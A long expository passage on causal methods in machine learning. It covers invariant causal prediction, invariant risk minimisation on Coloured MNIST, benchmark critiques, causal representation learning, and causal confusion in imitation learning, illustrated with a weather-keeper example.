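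Whether low power is dangerous depends on whether the other assumptions hold. Suppose the keeper has 200 days from each season. A standard test will almost certainly detect the rise in the overall storm rate, but more often than not it will miss the smaller changes among days with the same needle reading. If the log includes pressure, the needle alone and pressure alone both pass. These two sets have nothing in common, so the method reports nothing. If the log omits pressure, the needle is the only candidate. The empty set fails and the needle passes, so the method reports that the needle causes storms. With 2,000 days per season, the needle would fail too. Peters and colleagues argue that hidden variables will usually cause every set to be rejected, but for this log that is true only when the sample is large.

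Some hidden confounding is manageable in linear models. Let X = H + U and Y = 2X + H, where H is hidden, and suppose that a second environment adds independent noise to X. Regressing Y on X gives different slopes in the two environments, so the basic test rejects X. But Y − cX has the same distribution in both only if c = 2, which is the true effect. Peters and colleagues base an extended test on this idea. It requires that the environment not affect H, so it would not help the keeper, whose seasons act through the hidden variable. Searching over possible coefficients also takes a great deal of computation when there are many predictors.

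Environments defined by selection can produce wrong results with high confidence. Suppose the keeper wants to know what causes low pressure and splits the log into days with and without the flag, which the keeper raises based only on the needle. Pressure is low on 66% of flag days and 9% of other days, so the empty set fails. Among days with the same needle reading, low pressure is equally likely with or without the flag, so the needle passes, both alone and together with storms. Storms alone fail. The method therefore wrongly identifies the needle as a cause of air pressure, and more data will only make this error more certain. To exclude such cases, the variable used to split the data must not be an effect of the target.

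Peters and colleagues followed this rule in a study of 4,739 American school pupils. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college while at school, which a later degree cannot affect. Of 8,192 sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Across all of these, only a pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Nobody knows the true causes, so the study illustrates the procedure without testing its accuracy.

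Even properly randomised environments may differ in more ways than their labels suggest, as in the drug trial with extra visits from nurses. Mooij and colleagues raise this concern about the protein measurements by Sachs and colleagues. The experimenters divided the cells into batches essentially at random and added a different chemical to each. But different people may have handled the batches, or handled them at different times of day, so a difference between two batches need not be an effect of the chemical.

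## Why predictors based on appearance fail under shift

The keeper's log has a separate column for each variable, so a method can test whether storms depend on pressure or on the needle. An image classifier learns only from pixels and labels. Its data don't mark which pixel patterns belong to the object and which to its surroundings, so the classifier can learn a shortcut without its developers noticing.

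*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the photographs show cows on green pastures and camels in deserts, so the network can do well by relying on the colour of the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST is a controlled test of the problem, built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1, but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. Each digit is red or green, depending mostly on its final label.

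| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. In that data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right in 65% of cases, so the most accurate rule ignores shape. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, where guessing would have got 50%.

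More data of the same kind would not help, because a million pooled images would only confirm that colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour's reliability differs between the two training environments, and pooling discards this evidence against relying on it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of the original MNIST collection did something similar when they shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

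The example depends on the flipped labels because, without them, shape would always be right and the most accurate rule would use it. Even then, a network might rely partly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that large networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and that shortcuts, such as a large patch of green, are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest, such as a cow.

### Why images and labels are not enough

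Even a better learner could not tell from the pooled data that shape is what matters, because the data fit two opposite causal models equally well. In one, shape determines the label, with 25% errors, and the label determines the colour, with 15% errors. In the other, colour determines the label and the label determines the shape, with the same error rates. Observational data cannot distinguish a causal chain like this from its reverse.

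| Probability that the label is 1 | Shape → label → colour | Colour → label → shape |
|---|---|---|
| among red digits | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| among digits from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| if someone paints a random digit red | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| if someone replaces a random digit with one from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Keeping the two environments separate is also not enough to determine which model is correct. Under the second model, the change from 80% to 90% would mean that whoever labels the digits had started to read their colours more carefully. We can rule this out only by assuming that the process that generates the labels is the same in both environments, which is also the central assumption of invariant causal prediction.

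Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, prove a more general result. In their causal graph, the image affects the label because a person assigns the label by looking at the image. A hidden concept, such as the features that make something a waterbird, affects both. The environment directly affects only the image, for instance through which backgrounds appear with which birds. The image is a collider between the environment and the concept, so P(label | image) can change from one environment to the next. The effect of the image on the label, P(label | do(image)), stays the same, but it is not identifiable from images and labels alone because the concept is a hidden confounder.

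To identify the effect, they add three assumptions. An image consists of causal factors Z, which the labeller uses, and other features W, and the hidden concept does not confound Z directly. A neural representation of the image preserves everything in Z. And a second network, given the representation of one image together with another image, predicts what the labeller would say about the Z of the first combined with the W of the second. The back-door formula then gives

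P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | z, w) P(w).

The method pairs an image's representation with many other images and averages the predictions, so that the result does not depend on any one background. Mao and colleagues report gains of up to 40% on coloured digits and up to 25% on bird photographs in which the usual backgrounds are swapped. The gain was at most 8% on sketches of the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These results support the method but do not test its assumptions individually, and Mao and colleagues concede that the division into Z and W may not hold everywhere.

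### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to use the differences between environments instead. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. If Φ is the representation, w the classifier that uses it, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

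subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each e separately.

On Coloured MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour violates the constraint because the best classifier would assign the label indicated by colour a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies it because the corresponding probability is 75% in both.

The constraint is hard to optimise directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

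minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would reduce the error in that environment. A colour rule with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. With the usual logarithmic loss, these penalties total about 0.015λ. A shape rule with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its loss, summed over both environments, is 0.28 higher. Its loss plus penalty is therefore lower than this colour rule's only if λ is above about 19.

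IRM works under some changes between environments that make invariant causal prediction fail. Suppose X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20, while a regression on X₁ alone has slope 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would still reject X₁ because the variance of the noise in Y changes. IRM accepts X₁ because it only requires the expected value of Y given the representation to stay the same.

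For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments extends to all environments under certain conditions. The target must depend linearly, with independent noise, on some hidden features that can be recovered from the inputs. The training environments must be sufficiently diverse, and there must be more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, this means more than 12 environments. In their simulations with 20 inputs, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training did.

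"Invariant Risk Minimization" does not prove a corresponding result for non-linear problems, which include recognising digits. On Coloured MNIST, IRM still had an accuracy of 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 70.8% in training. A model trained in the ordinary way on grey versions of the same images reached 73.0%, so IRM had learned from two environments to ignore most of the colour.

### Too few environments

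*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines when the invariant risk minimization (IRM) objective leads to the right answer, given unlimited data. In the paper's model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently in each. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest training error relies on environmental features.

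For example, suppose there are two environmental features with noise of variance 1. For images with a positive label, their averages are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. For negative labels, the signs are reversed. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for positive labels in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a new environment where both averages are −1 for positive labels, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have revealed the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same relationship to the label in all three. Real images may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets include that many environments.

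For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. During training, it is almost indistinguishable from the best invariant predictor. By their bound, with 1,000 environmental features, the two differ on fewer than one in 30 trillion training inputs. This holds even when the test environments are only moderately further from the training environments than a typical training input is from its own environment's average. In such test environments, the predictor behaves almost exactly like one produced by ordinary training. If the environmental correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

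The non-linear result is weaker evidence against IRM than the linear one. It proves that the objective cannot exclude such a predictor, but not that training a real network would produce one. In the linear case with too few environments, the optimum is wrong, so better optimisation brings the model closer to a wrong solution.

### Ordinary training on the benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, then tested how such methods perform in realistic conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) presented DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets that each cover several environments. They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the best existing methods.

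They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models. IRM, for example, needs a value for λ. A developer who chooses it by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments will favour colour, which is right 85% of the time, over shape, which is right 75% of the time. Choosing it by accuracy in the test environment would require data that the method is supposed to do without.

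This may explain much of the difference between the original result for IRM and a later comparison in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022). When the link between colour and label was reversed at test time, ordinary training reached 21.1% accuracy and IRM 21.5%. Twelve other methods scored between 20% and 28%, and the paper's own method scored 59.9%. When the reversed environment was one of the two used for training, ordinary training reached 68% or 69% in the remaining environment. Colour then agreed with the label in only about half of the pooled training images, so using it would have done little to lower the training error.

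Arjovsky and colleagues had expected that ordinary training would often do well. When people label images consistently by looking at them, the relation between image and label will often be stable. They expected more trouble where the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

### Do causal predictors travel better?

The strongest evidence against restricting predictors to causes comes from tabular data about people. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used existing research to select a set of features that almost certainly affect the target and a wider set that plausibly do. They then trained models on each set and on all features, and tested them in new environments.

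The models with all features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, both in the training environments and in the new ones. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when the environment changed. Even adding effects of the target helped. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models that used only the selected causes.

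Nastl and Hardt say that these results do not contradict the theory. A predictor based on all direct causes of the target minimises the worst error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Their tasks probably don't include all the direct causes, and nothing suggests that the new environments are close to the worst case. Some of the causal sets were also very small. The causal model for predicting deaths in hospital used five features, while the full model used 7,491. Nastl and Hardt conclude that proponents of causal methods should provide real benchmarks on which these methods succeed.

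Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's study. They found that many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income prediction task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. For many other features, this relation hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders, and in both cases the theory gives no reason to expect the causal model to perform better. This explains the result well for those three tasks, but it also supports Nastl and Hardt's point that the theory's assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice.

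Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a target

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the others, and s = 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all features was more accurate. When s became −1, the model with x alone was. Their two cases leave out the range in between, which is easy to calculate. If r is independent of x, the noise has variance 1 and bᵀr has variance B in training, the squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features and 1 + s²B with x alone. Leaving out r is therefore better only if s falls below one half. The simulation is really about stability and not causation, since r affects y in the equation as written.

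The same trade-off applies to the needle when nobody records pressure. A forecaster can use the old storm rates for each reading (0.66 and 0.13) or ignore the needle and always forecast 0.31. Suppose wear makes the needle read low with probability 0.8 under low pressure and 0.2 under normal pressure. Using the needle then gives an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the constant forecast. With the heavier wear described earlier (0.6 and 0.4), the needle's error rises to 0.26, so the constant forecast is better.

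Benchmarks can favour ordinary training simply because their shifts are mild. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". A method that gives up training accuracy for stability is unlikely to beat ordinary training on such a benchmark. Coloured MNIST has the opposite pattern, because using colour raises a model's accuracy in training but lowers it at test time. A method that fails on the usual benchmarks may therefore still be useful when a correlation reverses, but success on Coloured MNIST does not show that it will help with ordinary changes of hospital or region.

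### A few labelled cases from the new environment

More recent work moves away from the choice between causal features and all features. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why ordinary training often performs better. The available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, these features may predict poorly in the new environment. The paper therefore studies a developer who also has a few labelled cases from that environment.

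One example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The developer knows that one symptom looks different in the new population because skin tones differ, but doesn't know whether the other symptom has changed too. The developer can train two models on the large old dataset, one using only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom, then use cases from the new population to choose between them.

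The number of new cases needed to choose between the candidates depends on the margin Δ, the difference between their errors in the new environment. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a carefully designed procedure can succeed with on the order of 1/Δ new cases if the old dataset is large and the feature distribution has not changed too much. No procedure can do reliably better. With a margin of 0.01, this means on the order of 100 cases, whereas picking the candidate with the lower error on the new cases may take on the order of 10,000.

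Large changes in the mechanisms tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful after large shifts. If the margin is small, the new cases aren't enough to reliably identify the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one also does little harm. The result is consistent with both sides of the dispute. It doesn't show how often real shifts are large enough to matter, and the proofs don't cover neural networks that learn their own features.

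### Changing the nuisance on purpose

A developer with a simulator can create an environment in which the shortcut fails rather than wait for one. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) applies this idea to world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. If a background pattern usually appears when a robot is about to hit a block at a certain angle, a world model may use the pattern to predict how the block will move. To prevent this, Resani and Shi create "context twins", which have the same physical state and action but different backgrounds, and penalise the model if its predictions for the twins differ.

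They first tested this in a simulated pushing task where the model received the physical variables directly, with some sensor noise. A vector of irrelevant variables had a 0.95 correlation with contact geometry in training, and this correlation was reversed at test time. The ordinary model's prediction error was 2.9 times as high after the reversal. With context twins, the error after the reversal was 44% lower in one training run and 55% lower in another, which closed 72% and 85% of the gap. The error under training conditions rose by only about 4%. They excluded a third run because they had used it to choose the penalty strength.

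The twins worked less well when the model had to learn its own variables from pixels. Measured in those learned variables, the penalty reduced the background's influence on the predicted effects of actions by 20% in one setting and by 46% to 47% in another, but the predictions became less accurate. In the first setting, the background's influence did not shrink when it was measured after converting the predictions back into pixels.

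Another part of Do-JEPA uses pairs of runs that start from the same saved state and differ only in the action. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes, so anything the runs share tends to cancel. In a task where a robot finger pushes a block, this training reduced the background's influence on predicted effects by about 66% without any context twins, compared with a model trained on the same runs but not on their differences. However, it reduced the error in predicting how actions moved the block by only 3.9% on average when the visual shortcut was reversed, and by about 20% when the block's mass and friction were changed.

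Models trained from scratch in this way were also 51% to 53% worse at predicting what would happen next. Adding the comparison only in a short final stage of training avoided this drop in performance.

Both techniques depend on knowing what to change. The simulator must be able to restore a state exactly, and for context twins the developers must know a nuisance they can change without affecting the physics. Distances between learned variables also need not match physical distances. Resani and Shi found that two directions in the model's learned space accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error. A penalty that treats all directions alike can therefore make the model look much less sensitive to the background without improving its physical predictions.

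## Recovering causal variables from raw data

Most of the causal methods described so far start from a list of variables, such as pressure, needle and storm. A camera records only pixels, and few people want to know the effect of changing a single pixel. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables and their causal graph from such recordings. It usually assumes that hidden causal variables Z produce the recorded data X through an unknown mixing function g:

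X = g(Z)

The mixing function must be one-to-one, so that different hidden states never produce the same recording. It must also be the same in every environment, which excludes shifts such as a new camera lens.

### Why passive recordings are not enough

Suppose the keeper buys a weather station with two sensors that both respond to air pressure and temperature. Let P and T be the deviations of pressure and temperature from their averages, in units that give each a variance of 1. They are independent and Gaussian, and the sensors record

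X₁ = P + T

X₂ = T − P.

The keeper sees the readings but doesn't know these formulas. Now rotate the two hidden variables by an angle θ:

A = P cos θ + T sin θ

B = T cos θ − P sin θ

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the sum of their squares. Since A² + B² = P² + T², A and B are also independent standard Gaussians. With a 45-degree rotation, A is X₁/√2 and B is X₂/√2, so each sensor seems to measure a separate quantity. No number of readings can show whether the station responds to pressure and temperature or to A and B.

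Non-Gaussian variables would remove this ambiguity if the mixing were linear, much as they reveal causal direction in LiNGAM, but they don't help if the mixing may be non-linear. An analyst can transform each hidden variable to be Gaussian, rotate the pair and reverse the transformations, which gives new independent variables with the original distributions. In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) credit the general impossibility result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019).

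Assuming that the hidden variables affect one another doesn't make them identifiable either. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that one can treat the causal mechanisms as part of the mixing function. The independent noise terms then explain the data as well as the causal variables do.

### How interventions break the tie

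Suppose a climate control system sets the temperature at random in a second dataset, with a variance of 4. The variance of each sensor rises from 2 to 5, and the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.6. If the hidden variables are P and T, only T has changed. If they are A and B, the variables rotated by 45 degrees, both have changed and they have become dependent. An analyst who assumes the system acted on only one hidden variable can reject this rotation. The same argument excludes all other rotations except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or reverse their signs.

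Comparing the two datasets also reveals which combination of readings measures temperature. The log of the ratio between their probability densities is

log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = constant + (3/32)(x₁ + x₂)²

where p₀ is the density of the passive readings and p₁ the density under the intervention. The ratio depends only on the sum of the readings, which is 2T. The keeper can therefore recover the temperature, up to its unit and sign, without a thermometer.

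This doesn't identify the other variable. Let P′ = P + T. A model in which temperature affects P′, and the sensors record P′ and 2T − P′, fits both datasets as well as the true one. To exclude it, someone could put the station in a chamber that sets the pressure at random, with a variance of 4. Both sensors would then have a variance of 5. Under the alternative model, the chamber would control P′ and cut it off from temperature, so a variance of 5 in the first sensor would mean a variance of 9 in the second.

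The argument fails if the chamber might have changed only the noise in P′ and left the influence of temperature in place, because the rival model would then fit all three datasets. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that if every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

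### The main theorems

Most of the theorems therefore require perfect interventions. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention perfect if it removes a variable's dependence on its causes, even if the variable's value remains random, as the needle's did under the keeper's coin toss. A do-intervention is the special case that fixes the value.

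*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves that when both the mixing and the mechanisms are linear, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough for identifiability and, in the worst case, necessary. One fewer is enough when the variables are given. Other results relax the assumptions about the mixing function or the mechanisms. For example, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows any dependence among the hidden variables.

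| | Mixing function | Hidden mechanisms | Interventions on each hidden variable | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one perfect | variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | any | one do-intervention | variables up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth one-to-one function | linear with Gaussian noise | one perfect, with a random value | variables up to order and scale; graph |
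| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth one-to-one function | any | two different perfect ones, in known pairs | variables up to order and a one-to-one transformation of each; graph |
| Varıcı and colleagues | any smooth one-to-one function | any | two different perfect ones, pairs unknown | same as the previous row |

All the results except the fourth also use passive data. None requires the analyst to know in advance which hidden variable an intervention acted on, but the fourth requires knowing which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. Varıcı and colleagues drop this requirement and, by using passive data, also avoid assuming faithfulness. If there are only two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need just one perfect intervention on each, along with passive data and a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences between the distributions.

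The proof by Ahuja and colleagues shows how a do-intervention isolates a variable. An encoder computes candidate variables from each recording, and a polynomial decoder reconstructs the recording from them. If the polynomials have degree two and a candidate contained the square of a true variable, the candidate's own square would have degree four, which the true mixing function could not match. Each candidate must therefore be a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. The method then requires one candidate to stay constant in all recordings made while someone held the temperature fixed. The other variables still vary in those recordings, so this candidate can depend only on temperature.

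Under weaker interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence, Squires et al. and Buchholz et al. can recover which variables are upstream of which others, but not the individual arrows. Do-interventions are enough for the polynomial result, but Buchholz et al. have to exclude them because their argument works only if the intervened variable keeps some randomness.

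### What order and scale leave open

Recovering variables "up to permutation and scaling" means that the analyst knows neither their names nor their units. In the weather station, the method might return two columns, one equal to −3T and the other to 0.5P, without indicating which is temperature. To find out, the analyst would have to compare the columns with a thermometer or watch how they respond to a heater. Under the two most general theorems, a column could be the cube of the temperature, so equal steps in the column need not be equal steps in degrees.

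These ambiguities don't affect every causal conclusion. All the remaining solutions have the same graph apart from its labels, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that they also agree on the strength of the causal influences between variables, when strength is measured in a way that doesn't depend on units. But an instruction to raise the first column by one unit has no physical meaning until somebody calibrates that column.

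Identification also does not guarantee that the recovered model correctly describes what the available actions do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where the data identify a model up to permutation and scaling, but the model is not valid for the interventions in question. Guaranteeing validity requires further assumptions about how actions correspond to interventions.

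### A test in a light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data that satisfies the methods' assumptions. Buchholz and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on computer-drawn images of balls whose coordinates were the hidden variables. With five balls (ten coordinates), the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.94.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical apparatus in which a light source shines through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera, with light sensors along the path. The five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers controlled all five, so they knew the true values. They also chose how the variables depended on one another, so the experiment tests assumptions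 about the mixing function but not about causal mechanisms in nature.

The mixing follows simple physics. Image brightness is roughly proportional to the strength of the lights, except where the camera is overexposed. It also varies with the squared cosine of the angle between the two filters, plus a small constant for the light that always gets through. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal each filter's angle. An ordinary network trained on images labelled with the settings could reliably recover all five, so the images contain the necessary information.

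The researchers first tested Buchholz and colleagues' method, giving it 60,000 images, with 10,000 taken without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each variable. For comparison, the researchers replaced the real images with images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the true variables | 0.29 | 0.89 |
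| Average number of errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

Five runs on the real images returned very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from the flickering lights and the camera. The theory allows for noise that is simply added to the image, but the strength of the noise in the tunnel depends on the filters.

The second method is designed to recover variables that affect several kinds of measurement, or "views". It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors together. It failed to recover the filter angles, even though two other sensors measured them almost directly, because the part of the network that processed the images didn't learn to extract them. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and requires labels showing which variable each intervention acted on. On average, its recovered variables explained only 9% of the variation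 in the settings they were supposed to represent, and 12% with simulated data.

Noise cannot be the main explanation for these two failures, because both methods did about as badly on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues searched over many training settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and consulted the inventors of the first two methods, but they couldn't rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. They also left out a step originally used to select CITRIS models, because it requires access to the true variables.

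The results don't contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. But they are strong evidence that the methods, in the form available to practitioners, are not ready for messier systems. Success would have been weaker evidence that the methods are ready, since a method could work in the tunnel and fail elsewhere.

Real applications often have no known ground truth to compare results with. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations. To measure accuracy under more realistic conditions, they had to treat the fitted model as the truth and simulate data from it. The effects in that model were small, so they used sample sizes from one million to 100 million.

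### Inferring actions from images

*Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (Alimisis and Diou, 2025) has the more modest aim of identifying an action from images taken before and after it. A network converts each image into a list of numbers and subtracts the first list from the second. Anything that stays the same, such as the wallpaper, should cancel. Training also encourages the differences to involve few numbers and to be similar when the same action is performed on different objects, such as opening a door or a box.

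| Share of actions identified correctly | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Best earlier method, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms, one object | 96% | 75% | 54% |
| Simulated rooms, several objects | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| Real kitchens | 59% | 34% | 27% |

In the one-object scenes, the method's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on new kinds of object, compared with 42 for the best earlier method. In the kitchens, it was more accurate than its closest competitor on both familiar and new objects, but both methods lost 25 points under the shift.

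Subtraction seems to account for most of the improvement. In the one-object scenes, a standard model with the same type of image network reached 47% on new kinds of object. Subtracting the two representations raised this to 67%, and adding the other training objectives raised it to 75%. Every training pair came with a label naming the action, so these results do not show that a network can discover causal variables by itself. The method also assumes that an action changes the representation in much the same way for every object, which Alimisis and Diou acknowledge as a limitation.

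### When nobody can intervene on the hidden variables

One objection to the theorems is that people can rarely intervene on variables they haven't yet identified. It is even harder to know that an intervention affected exactly one of them. Squires and colleagues suggest exposing cells to different small molecules, each of which would disrupt a single mechanism. They concede that many molecules disrupt more than one, and propose filtering those out. Interventional data are common in genetics and robotics, but a photograph collection or a hospital archive may contain none.

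One reply is that other kinds of data can replace interventions. Ahuja and colleagues list methods that use additional labels, such as the time of a recording, or that assume only a few hidden variables change from one moment to the next. Several views of the same scene can also help, because they share only some hidden variables.

The proof by Ahuja and colleagues still holds if, instead of setting the temperature, the keeper selects passive recordings from times when the temperature happened to have the same value, provided that the other variables still vary freely. Such a selection is as good as an intervention for finding out which combination of readings measures temperature, though it could be badly misleading for estimating the effect of temperature, as the days with a low needle were. The keeper would need some way to pick out those times, such as a thermostat light that comes on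 at a certain temperature.

The reply is sound in theory, but each substitute requires its own assumptions. Recordings over time help little if many variables change at once, and multiple views separate groups of variables but not the variables within a group. Some methods also need information nearly as hard to get as an intervention. CITRIS still needs interventions and a record of their targets, and in the light tunnel the researchers told the multiview method which variables each pair of views shared. The multiview method's partial success with the colours is the best result from real measurements in that study.

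If someone can measure the relevant variables for even a limited set of recordings, ordinary supervised training may be the better choice, as it was in the tunnel. However, it can still learn shortcuts.

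## Acting on recorded data when relevant variables are hidden

An agent often has to learn from records of what others did, because letting it experiment would be slow or dangerous. Hospitals have years of treatment records, and car makers have recordings of human drivers. But the doctors and drivers often acted on information that the records omit. When the agent takes over, its actions no longer depend on that information, so the distribution changes even if the rest of the world stays the same.

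*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe an aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe. Such patients tend to do badly anyway, so the treatment can look harmful in the records even if it helps. An agent that cannot see severity would treat severe and mild cases in the proportions in which they arrive, so its results would differ from the recorded ones.

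### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, an agent learns to predict what an expert would do and then does it. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well and is easier to detect than a pedestrian, but it is an effect of braking. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light won't brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this problem causal misidentification.

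Covering the light may not be enough, because an agent that sees the last few moments can often infer what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose drivers brake 5% of the time, and a driver who is braking at one moment has a 90% chance of still braking at the next. A network that repeats the driver's last action is then right 99% of the time on the recordings, but on the road it would never start to brake.

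Testing the network on more recordings would not expose the fault, because causally confused agents make few errors on recorded data but perform poorly once they act (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*).

The remedies differ in what they require. De Haan and colleagues first convert the observations into separate variables, then train a policy that can work with any subset of them as the assumed causes of the expert's actions. They find the right subset by letting the agent act. With 20 variables, there are about a million subsets. They validated the method only in synthetic settings simpler than the realistic ones where they had seen the problem. The copycat method can do without access to the environment only because its designers already know that the previous action is the misleading cue. Pfrommer and colleagues' method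 requires the ability to set the system's initial state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards a variable that influences the expert, and they applied it to two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target.

### When imitation is possible

Causal confusion can occur even if the agent sees everything the expert saw. If the expert saw more, imitation may fail however carefully the agent chooses its cues. Suppose a harbour master measures the air pressure and closes the harbour on exactly the days when it is low. A successor has only the barometer needle and a log of past closures. If the successor copies the frequencies in the log, the harbour closes on 79% of days when the needle is low and about 5% of other days. It is still closed on 30% of days overall, but it is now open during a storm on 13% of days, up from 7%.

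If the old harbour master had also relied on the needle alone, the successor would do exactly as well. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the general condition. There must be a set Z of variables that the agent can observe before acting and that blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome. An agent that chooses each action x with its recorded frequency P(x | z) then reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes:

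Σ_{z,x} P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z) = Σ_{z,x} P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(y)

The agent doesn't need a record of the outcomes to imitate the expert. Z can also leave out some of what the expert used. For example, if the harbour master was also stricter on Sundays, Z can omit the day of the week as long as storms are equally likely on all days. When no suitable Z exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee successful imitation, although the particular frequencies in the data sometimes still allow it. The condition guarantees only that the agent's results will be as good as the expert's, which may not be very good.

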